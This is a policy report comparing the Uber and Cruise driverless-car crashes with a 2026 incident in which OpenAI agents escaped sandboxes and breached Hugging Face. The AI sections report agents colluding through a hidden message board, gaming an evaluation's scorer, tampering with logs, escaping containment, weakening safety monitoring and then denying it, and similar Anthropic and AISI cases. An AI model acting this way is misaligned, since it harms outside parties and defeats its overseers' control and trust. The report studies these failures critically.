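The state notification laws are a durable reform. They have lasted far longer than five years and survived repeated attempts to replace them with weaker federal rules. But they only partly address insecure data, because a company can comply fully and still have all its records stolen. Free credit freezes are also durable, but they are a much smaller reform.

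The 2022 act has no label yet. More than four years after it passed, its main duties still apply to no one, although Congress has not weakened it and a change of president did not end it. Its fifth anniversary is in March 2027.

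## Driverless car accidents: Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

The two best-known driverless car accidents each had one identifiable victim on a public street, whereas few victims of a data breach can show which breach harmed them. In March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Uber and GM both later gave up developing robotaxis (driverless taxis). Their competitors continued, and the main new federal rule required companies to report crashes.

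### What the car in Tempe detected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data the car recorded.

At about 10 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software, was travelling at about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact from about 350 feet away, several times the distance the car needed to stop.

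| Seconds before impact | What the software classed Herzberg as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
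| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block, but it never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian.

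The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car still did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but no alarm sounded to alert her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

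Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision. At 43 mph, the car needed about 27 metres to stop under the software's braking limit but had only about 22. Braking at once would still have reduced the force of the impact. Uber had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking system, whose radar interfered with Uber's.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

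### Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight

Uber put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it cut back to one so that it could run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). The driver in Tempe had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in automated mode, and people monitoring a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention.

Uber banned phones and pointed a camera at every driver, but managers rarely looked at the video unless somebody reported a problem. In about the ten months before the crash, they caught 18 drivers using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in Tempe. Uber's driverless unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or full-time safety manager.

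Arizona had encouraged companies to test self-driving cars there by requiring very little of them. A 2015 order from the governor let them start without applying. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside, but the state had no process for checking it. Uber always had someone in the car, so it did not have to file anything.

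Eight days after Herzberg's death, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing but did not change the rules for anyone else. In November 2019, the NTSB pointed out that other companies could still test in the state exactly as Uber had.

California already required a permit, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could ask for more evidence before granting one. Pennsylvania had no guidance when Uber began testing there. The state published guidance four months after the crash, and officials told the NTSB that Uber's conduct in Tempe had strongly influenced it. Applying for approval was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application. In 2022 Pennsylvania passed a law that made a state certificate compulsory and also allowed cars with nobody inside.

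The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, relied on voluntary safety reports from companies. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March and kept them voluntary.

Congress had a bill ready in 2018. The House had passed it the previous September, but its main purpose was to help companies by exempting more driverless cars from vehicle standards and overriding some state rules. A few senators were already objecting before the crash, which strengthened their case and helped stop the bill. The Senate version died at the end of the year.

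### Uber's retreat

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May. On 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash, it resumed testing on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. Each car carried two people and drove no faster than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and Uber had removed the one-second delay. A new camera alerted supervisors when a driver looked away for several seconds.

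Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. Because Uber ran the test itself and already knew the scenario, the result shows only that those particular faults could be fixed.

Uber expected to finish building its new safety management system in 2024, but it sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020. As part of the deal, Uber invested $400 million in Aurora. The Tempe crash had damaged the project, but the unit was also losing a great deal of money, and the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides. It is hard to say how much the crash contributed to the decision to sell.

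Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia paused their road tests after the crash and later resumed them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began charging passengers in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe, in December 2018, at first with safety drivers. In October 2020 it opened rides without a driver to the public there. Since 2023 Uber has offered Waymo's cars through its app.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Only the driver faced a criminal penalty, although the NTSB had attributed responsibility to the driver, the company and the state.

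### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), the car's software classified the impact as a side collision and began to pull over with the woman still underneath. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the car dragged her another 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived.

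Cruise staff met officials from several agencies the next day. Some employees already knew about the dragging, but Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that they had not told the colleagues giving the briefings. Cruise meant to play the full video at each meeting, but connection problems interfered with it at most of them, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. A later report, quoted in Fortune (2024), described this as letting the "video speak for itself". Cruise also gave reporters an incomplete account, because it was preoccupied with showing that a human driver had caused the accident.

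The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. By the end of the year, its chief executive had resigned. Cruise had also announced 900 layoffs, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its 195-page report, the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* quotes the report's description of the suspension as a "self-inflicted wound". The firm was investigating its own clients, so its finding on intent deserves some caution. In November 2024, ten months after the report, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had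 submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in total: $500,000 in that settlement, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry paying passengers. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by 10 December 2024, when it announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. By then, Cruise had resumed some testing with human drivers but had not resumed driverless passenger rides.

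### Why concealment did more damage than the crash

Cruise had a reasonable defence for the crash itself. A human driver had hit the woman first, and Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to fix the software fault that had made its car pull over. SiliconANGLE wrote that the accident alone should not have stopped the company's operations.

The omission was harder to repair. Officials have no independent view of what happens on an empty car, so they depend on its operator for video and data. Once the DMV found that Cruise had left out the worst part of an accident, it had reason to doubt everything else Cruise had told it, and no software update could fix that. (OpenAI ran into similar trouble in Australia in 2026 over a breach it disclosed late.)

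Concealment also gave officials an easier case to make. It is much simpler to establish whether Cruise told the DMV about the dragging than whether a robotaxi is safer than a human driver, which depends on disputed statistics about rare events. The DMV also had its own reputation to protect, because it had let Cruise keep driving for three weeks based on an incomplete account.

Uber's experience fits this explanation. Its car killed someone, but the company gave investigators a full set of data, was not prosecuted and was testing again within nine months. The comparison is loose, though, because Uber was dealing with Arizona and Cruise with California. The California DMV had also already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine, and the October suspension order cited the safety of the cars as well as the missing information. A frank account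 might still have led to a suspension, but probably a shorter one. Concealment explains less of GM's decision to close the business, which came 14 months later and had obvious financial reasons.

### The federal reporting order

Cruise filed the report it falsified only because federal law required one. NHTSA created this requirement in June 2021, when it used its existing powers to issue a Standing General Order to makers and operators of automated vehicles (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles*, 2021). The order also covers driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human stays responsible. Companies have to report a serious crash, such as one in which someone died or went to hospital or the car hit a pedestrian, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

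The order came more than three years after the Tempe crash, under a different president, and followed a series of crashes involving driver-assistance systems, so Herzberg's death can be only part of the reason for it.

NHTSA's Standing General Order at first gave companies one day to report a serious crash. A 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious ones, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023). In April 2025, NHTSA loosened the order as part of a policy meant to speed up the industry. The one-day deadline became five days from 16 June (Mayer Brown, 2025). One of the main changes, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), was that multiple companies no longer each had to report the same crash.

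Ending duplicate reports was sensible, since they had inflated the totals. The longer deadline is more debatable, because five days give a company time to get its facts right but also to decide how to present them before officials know anything.

The order was at one point due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq reported that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule before then. The reporting requirement still depended on the order in mid-2026. The agency was inviting comments on the reports until 25 June, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. The 2025 policy also widened exemptions from vehicle standards, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes, and added no test that driving software must pass.

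California remains much stricter. A company needs DMV permits to test or operate driverless cars, and permission from the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. Both requirements existed before the Cruise accident. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has also let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket.

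### Growth despite public fear

Waymo gave about 14 million rides in 2025, more than triple its 2024 total, but most Americans have never been in a driverless car. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, and about one in fourteen said they had ridden in one. That would be around 19 million people, which looks too high, because Waymo had given only about 20 million rides in total by the end of 2025, many of them to regular customers. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) puts recent use at 5%.

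The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has asked drivers about self-driving cars every year since 2016. In early 2017, 78% said they would be afraid to ride in one, according to Fortune (2017). By the end of that year, the figure had fallen to 63%. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports that the figure rose to 73% soon after the Tempe crash. It was still above 70% a year later.

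Tempe is the obvious explanation for that rise, but a larger rise, from 55% afraid in 2022 to 68% in 2023, has no such explanation, according to figures in Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. AAA did the 2023 interviews in January, almost nine months before the Cruise accident. The next survey, taken after the accident, found 66%, and that change is well within sampling error for a survey of about 900 people. In 2025, 61% were afraid and 13% said they would trust the car, InsideEVs reports.

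By contrast, AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), based on a separate annual survey, found that drivers had become less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis over those six years. Neither survey was much help in predicting the market, because a robotaxi company can fill its cars with the small minority who trust them, as long as regulators let it operate.

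### Withdrawal by a firm and reform of an industry

| | Tempe (2018) | Cruise (2023) | Federal reporting order (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a proposal ready? | Yes, but mainly to loosen federal rules | Existing permit rules were enough | NHTSA could write the order itself |
| Were the victims visible? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in crashes over several years |
| Did an agency have authority? | Arizona could suspend a company but reviewed no applications | Yes, the DMV | Yes |
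| Who gained from keeping the rule? | Hardly anyone in Arizona, which had no new rule | The DMV, and competitors that still had permits | NHTSA and safety researchers |
| What was left after one, five and ten years? | After one year, Uber on a one-mile loop; after five, Uber gone and competitors growing | After one year, tests with human drivers, and closure soon afterwards | In force after one year and, in looser form, after five |

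Uber's 2018 halt was a brief pullback, since the company resumed testing within a year and Arizona imposed no new binding requirements. Uber later sold its self-driving unit, and GM closed Cruise. Both companies withdrew permanently, but the hazard remained on the roads because other companies continued the work. Aurora took over Uber's engineers and went on to run driverless trucks in Texas, and Waymo expanded into the market Cruise had left.

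The reporting order counts as a durable reform. It lasted five years, through a change of president and a deliberate loosening of its requirements, and NHTSA used it to penalise Cruise. But it only gives officials information about crashes after they happen. California took Cruise's driverless cars off its streets using the powers of its permit system, which dates from 2014, before either accident.

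## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and what AI companies changed

California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road because Cruise needed a permit, but no American agency issues permits for training or testing AI models. So when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. It halted parts of its training twice in three months. The second halt covered its most advanced models and ended six days after the company announced it. But OpenAI now trains those models without internet access.

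### From May to July

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most a model could do. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable to Sol in scale.

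The behaviour had started two months earlier, in ordinary training. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traces it to 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent needed a missing file and left a note on that server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had used information from the board to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access around that time.

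On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. After an alert the next day, staff found the test and the message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents used the server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. This time responders found the break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Incident response leaders still did not realise how much the agents had cooperated. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

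A day later, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw and had started a new message board. They inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to the test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, copied four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services.

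Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's network led to an investigation that uncovered OpenAI's connection to the breach. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. It avoided the mistake Cruise made in letting officials find out about the dragging for themselves. However, one of OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI did not report that to the government until September.

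### The scale, and who investigated

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, testified to the Senate that about 10,000 agents were launched. About 1,200 used the shared message board, and about 700 took part in the breach. An agent means one run of a model on one task, and all 700 were running one of just two models. Agents running the same model tend to try similar things, which may be why so many found and used the board.

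Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they point out. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. The agents then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept cheated answers, and some tried to tamper with logs.

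Accounts differ slightly on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators thought the attack came mainly from attempts to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nobody has produced evidence that the agents meant to harm the company, but the pursuit of a test score was enough to cause a real intrusion.

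The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of computing credits it provided. OpenAI also set the limits of their work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while SC Magazine UK says their analysis went back to 26 June. Neither period includes May. The investigators studied the agents' behaviour, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and why they let the tests continue.

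### Bad training or bad security

OpenAI attributes the breach partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training without doing the task as intended. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received full reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the research model.

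Some of the test's tasks were also impossible or nearly impossible. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained its models to work for a long time without giving up, and the longer they worked on a hopeless task, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

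The communication also seems to have come from training. OpenAI teaches its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases they learned to cooperate without it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, became much more common. Once agents found the message board, other agents' requests drew them from their assigned tasks into shared projects.

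Critics blame ordinary security lapses, and OpenAI's own chronology gives them plenty of support. Many test runs shared one set of login details. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May, and in June they traced suspicious activity to the test but let it continue. They found the compromised server on 5 July, and tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. A human intruder might have got just as far. OpenAI partly accepts this criticism, calling the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.)

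The disagreement matters because preventing another breach depends on what caused this one. If poor security was the main cause, better isolation and more alert staff should be enough. If training rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, they will keep looking for gaps, and more capable models will find gaps that earlier ones missed. For this reason, researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect stronger security alone to fail.

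Later events partly support both sides. In September, after two months of work on containment, another OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone. But OpenAI's monitoring caught it within minutes, whereas the activity in May and June had continued for weeks. Most plausibly, training produced the behaviour, and poor security let it continue long enough to reach another company.

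### What OpenAI changed by August

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family and locked away the model files. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model and anything derived from it. Staff found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

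The breach was only one reason for the delay. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capability, which it defines as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Astra played no part in the breach, but its possible capability would have been a reason to tighten security even if the breach had not happened.

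OpenAI then required stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes, and extra barriers so that breaking into one system would not be enough to reach the internet. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

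That last rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when an alert reached the right people and they let the test run. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says the instructions it gives its models in public products can make attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times rarer. OpenAI ran these checks itself, on an incident it had already studied, so they deserve the same caution as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash.

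OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI pays for this partly to protect other people's servers, whereas a trading firm's risk controls protect the firm itself from bankruptcy. Monitoring is therefore an obvious expense for OpenAI to cut if public attention fades.

### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the sandbox's network restrictions. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more alignment training.

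Five days later, OpenAI paused training and testing of its latest models, and any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and other public products kept running. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also said it expected to pause again in future.

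On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The same day, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework.

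OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after that statement and six days after announcing the pause. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A pause is a weak safeguard if outsiders can't observe it and the company can end it three weeks before saying so, even when everyone involved acts in good faith.

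The terms of the restart were stricter than those in August. OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier models in training and will restore it when it judges its safeguards sufficient, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. OpenAI set this condition itself and also decides whether it has met it.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own sandboxes. The agents found flaws in nearly all of the few connections OpenAI had kept after July for jobs such as logging and checking identities. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents also escaped from hardened virtual machines and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. The exercise was expensive and its results were embarrassing, which is some evidence that the company took it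 seriously.

Two outside testers, METR and Redwood, had piloted a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI was still training its models offline on 18 November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from research to public release. OpenAI now halts a training job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Because the kill switch reportedly failed in September, an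 outside test of the 35-second figure would be useful.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked them. The system card, a safety document published with a model, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. On these results, the delay did not produce a clearly better-aligned model.

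| What OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Work with the research model | By 25 July | OpenAI has announced no restart |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in July and August | Resumed by 18 August |
| Training of its most advanced models | 25 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
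| Internet access during frontier training | Before the restart on 1 October | Still off on 18 November |

OpenAI lifted both training pauses well within the one-year limit that defines a brief pullback. The pauses could still lead to a binding duty if a legislature or regulator imposes one, and that question will stay open until at least July 2027. For now, the main remaining change is offline training, which OpenAI has said from the start it intends to end eventually.

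### Anthropic and the British test

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had similar incidents. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its Claude models had escaped a sandbox operated with an outside partner. In one, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

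Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases on 9 October. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam but called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

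Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. As of early December 2026, it had not announced an end to the suspension. Outsiders cannot tell whether every team is complying.

The two largest American developers of AI agents had chosen much the same remedy within a few weeks of each other. It is easy to explain and, for research models, easier to enforce than good behaviour. But customers use these agents on the open internet, so someone has to test how the models behave there before release. An imitation internet will leave out some of the situations that cause trouble, which will give both companies a valid technical reason, as well as a commercial one, to restore live access.

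Government testers can make the same mistake. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often said an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

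Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also described the replays as tests more often, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. A model that behaves well because it treats a scenario as a test may behave differently with a real target.

### Later disclosures and shared projects

OpenAI kept finding incidents as it searched its records. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to a Fortune count. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

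A company that honestly reports many incidents can look worse than one that never searched for them. METR's researchers had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before the August investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants every company to log such incidents and let independent investigators examine the causes of the worst ones. Aviation works roughly this way, except that airlines are required to take part.

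OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate voluntarily. They tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Google and Microsoft in 2023, lets members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The heads of both companies have since called for AI development to slow down. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so a joint slowdown would be easier to maintain, but neither company has committed to one that others could enforce.

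In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Investigators learned what had happened because the agents left their messages where people could read them and much of their reasoning was in plain English. Later models may leave less evidence, which helps explain her worry.

### Promises, practices and duties

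Most of the changes AI companies made in 2026 are practices they say they have adopted but nobody else has checked. These are worth more than promises, which require little of a company until it has to act on them, but less than practices that someone outside the company has confirmed.

| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to outside software, such as the compression tool Brotli | Verified practice | Anyone, because Brotli published the updates and a record of the flaw |
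| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Verified, but temporary | Anyone |
| OpenAI's offline training | Unverified practice | OpenAI, and outsiders only if an escaped agent leaves traces |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Unverified practice | OpenAI and reviewers it lets in |
| Shutdown of the research model | Unverified practice | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's suspension of live internet access | Unverified practice | Anthropic |
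| Safety documents before each frontier training run | Promise | Nobody outside until OpenAI publishes them |

None of these changes is itself legally required. The two that anyone can verify restricted how companies train their models the least. METR and Redwood are the most likely to check the others, but they can examine only what a company agrees to show them.

California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, offers one way to make a company's safety promises legally binding. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In August OpenAI said it would combine its new safeguards in its own framework. If that framework includes a rule requiring offline training, breaking the rule could violate state law. OpenAI could still remove the rule later, as long as it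 published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

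## The United States government's response to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only American law in force that required AI developers to report serious safety incidents, and state officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet its reporting threshold. Since then, officials have investigated OpenAI, held a Senate hearing and taken the company to court. By early December, none of this had led to a new safety duty for AI developers. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, but legislators almost certainly settled the main terms of both before the breach became public.

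### What the rules covered in July

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions to pass it.

The law's main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Besides publishing and following a safety framework, they must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An incident counts if one of these things happens:

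- Someone dies or suffers an injury because the developer lost control of a model, or because an outsider got at the files that make up a trained model.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law sets the scale of a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

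The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The third condition comes closest to being met, because the agents tried to tamper with logs to hide their cheating. But that condition applies only if the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. State breach laws that exempt low-risk breaches give companies a similar advantage.

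Another part of SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address the risks of models it uses only internally, including the risk that they get around oversight. The law therefore required OpenAI to plan for this kind of failure, but it didn't require the company to tell anyone when it happened.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That bill might not have done better on this point. It counted a model acting on its own as an incident even if no one was injured, but only if that demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster.

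New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 315 also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

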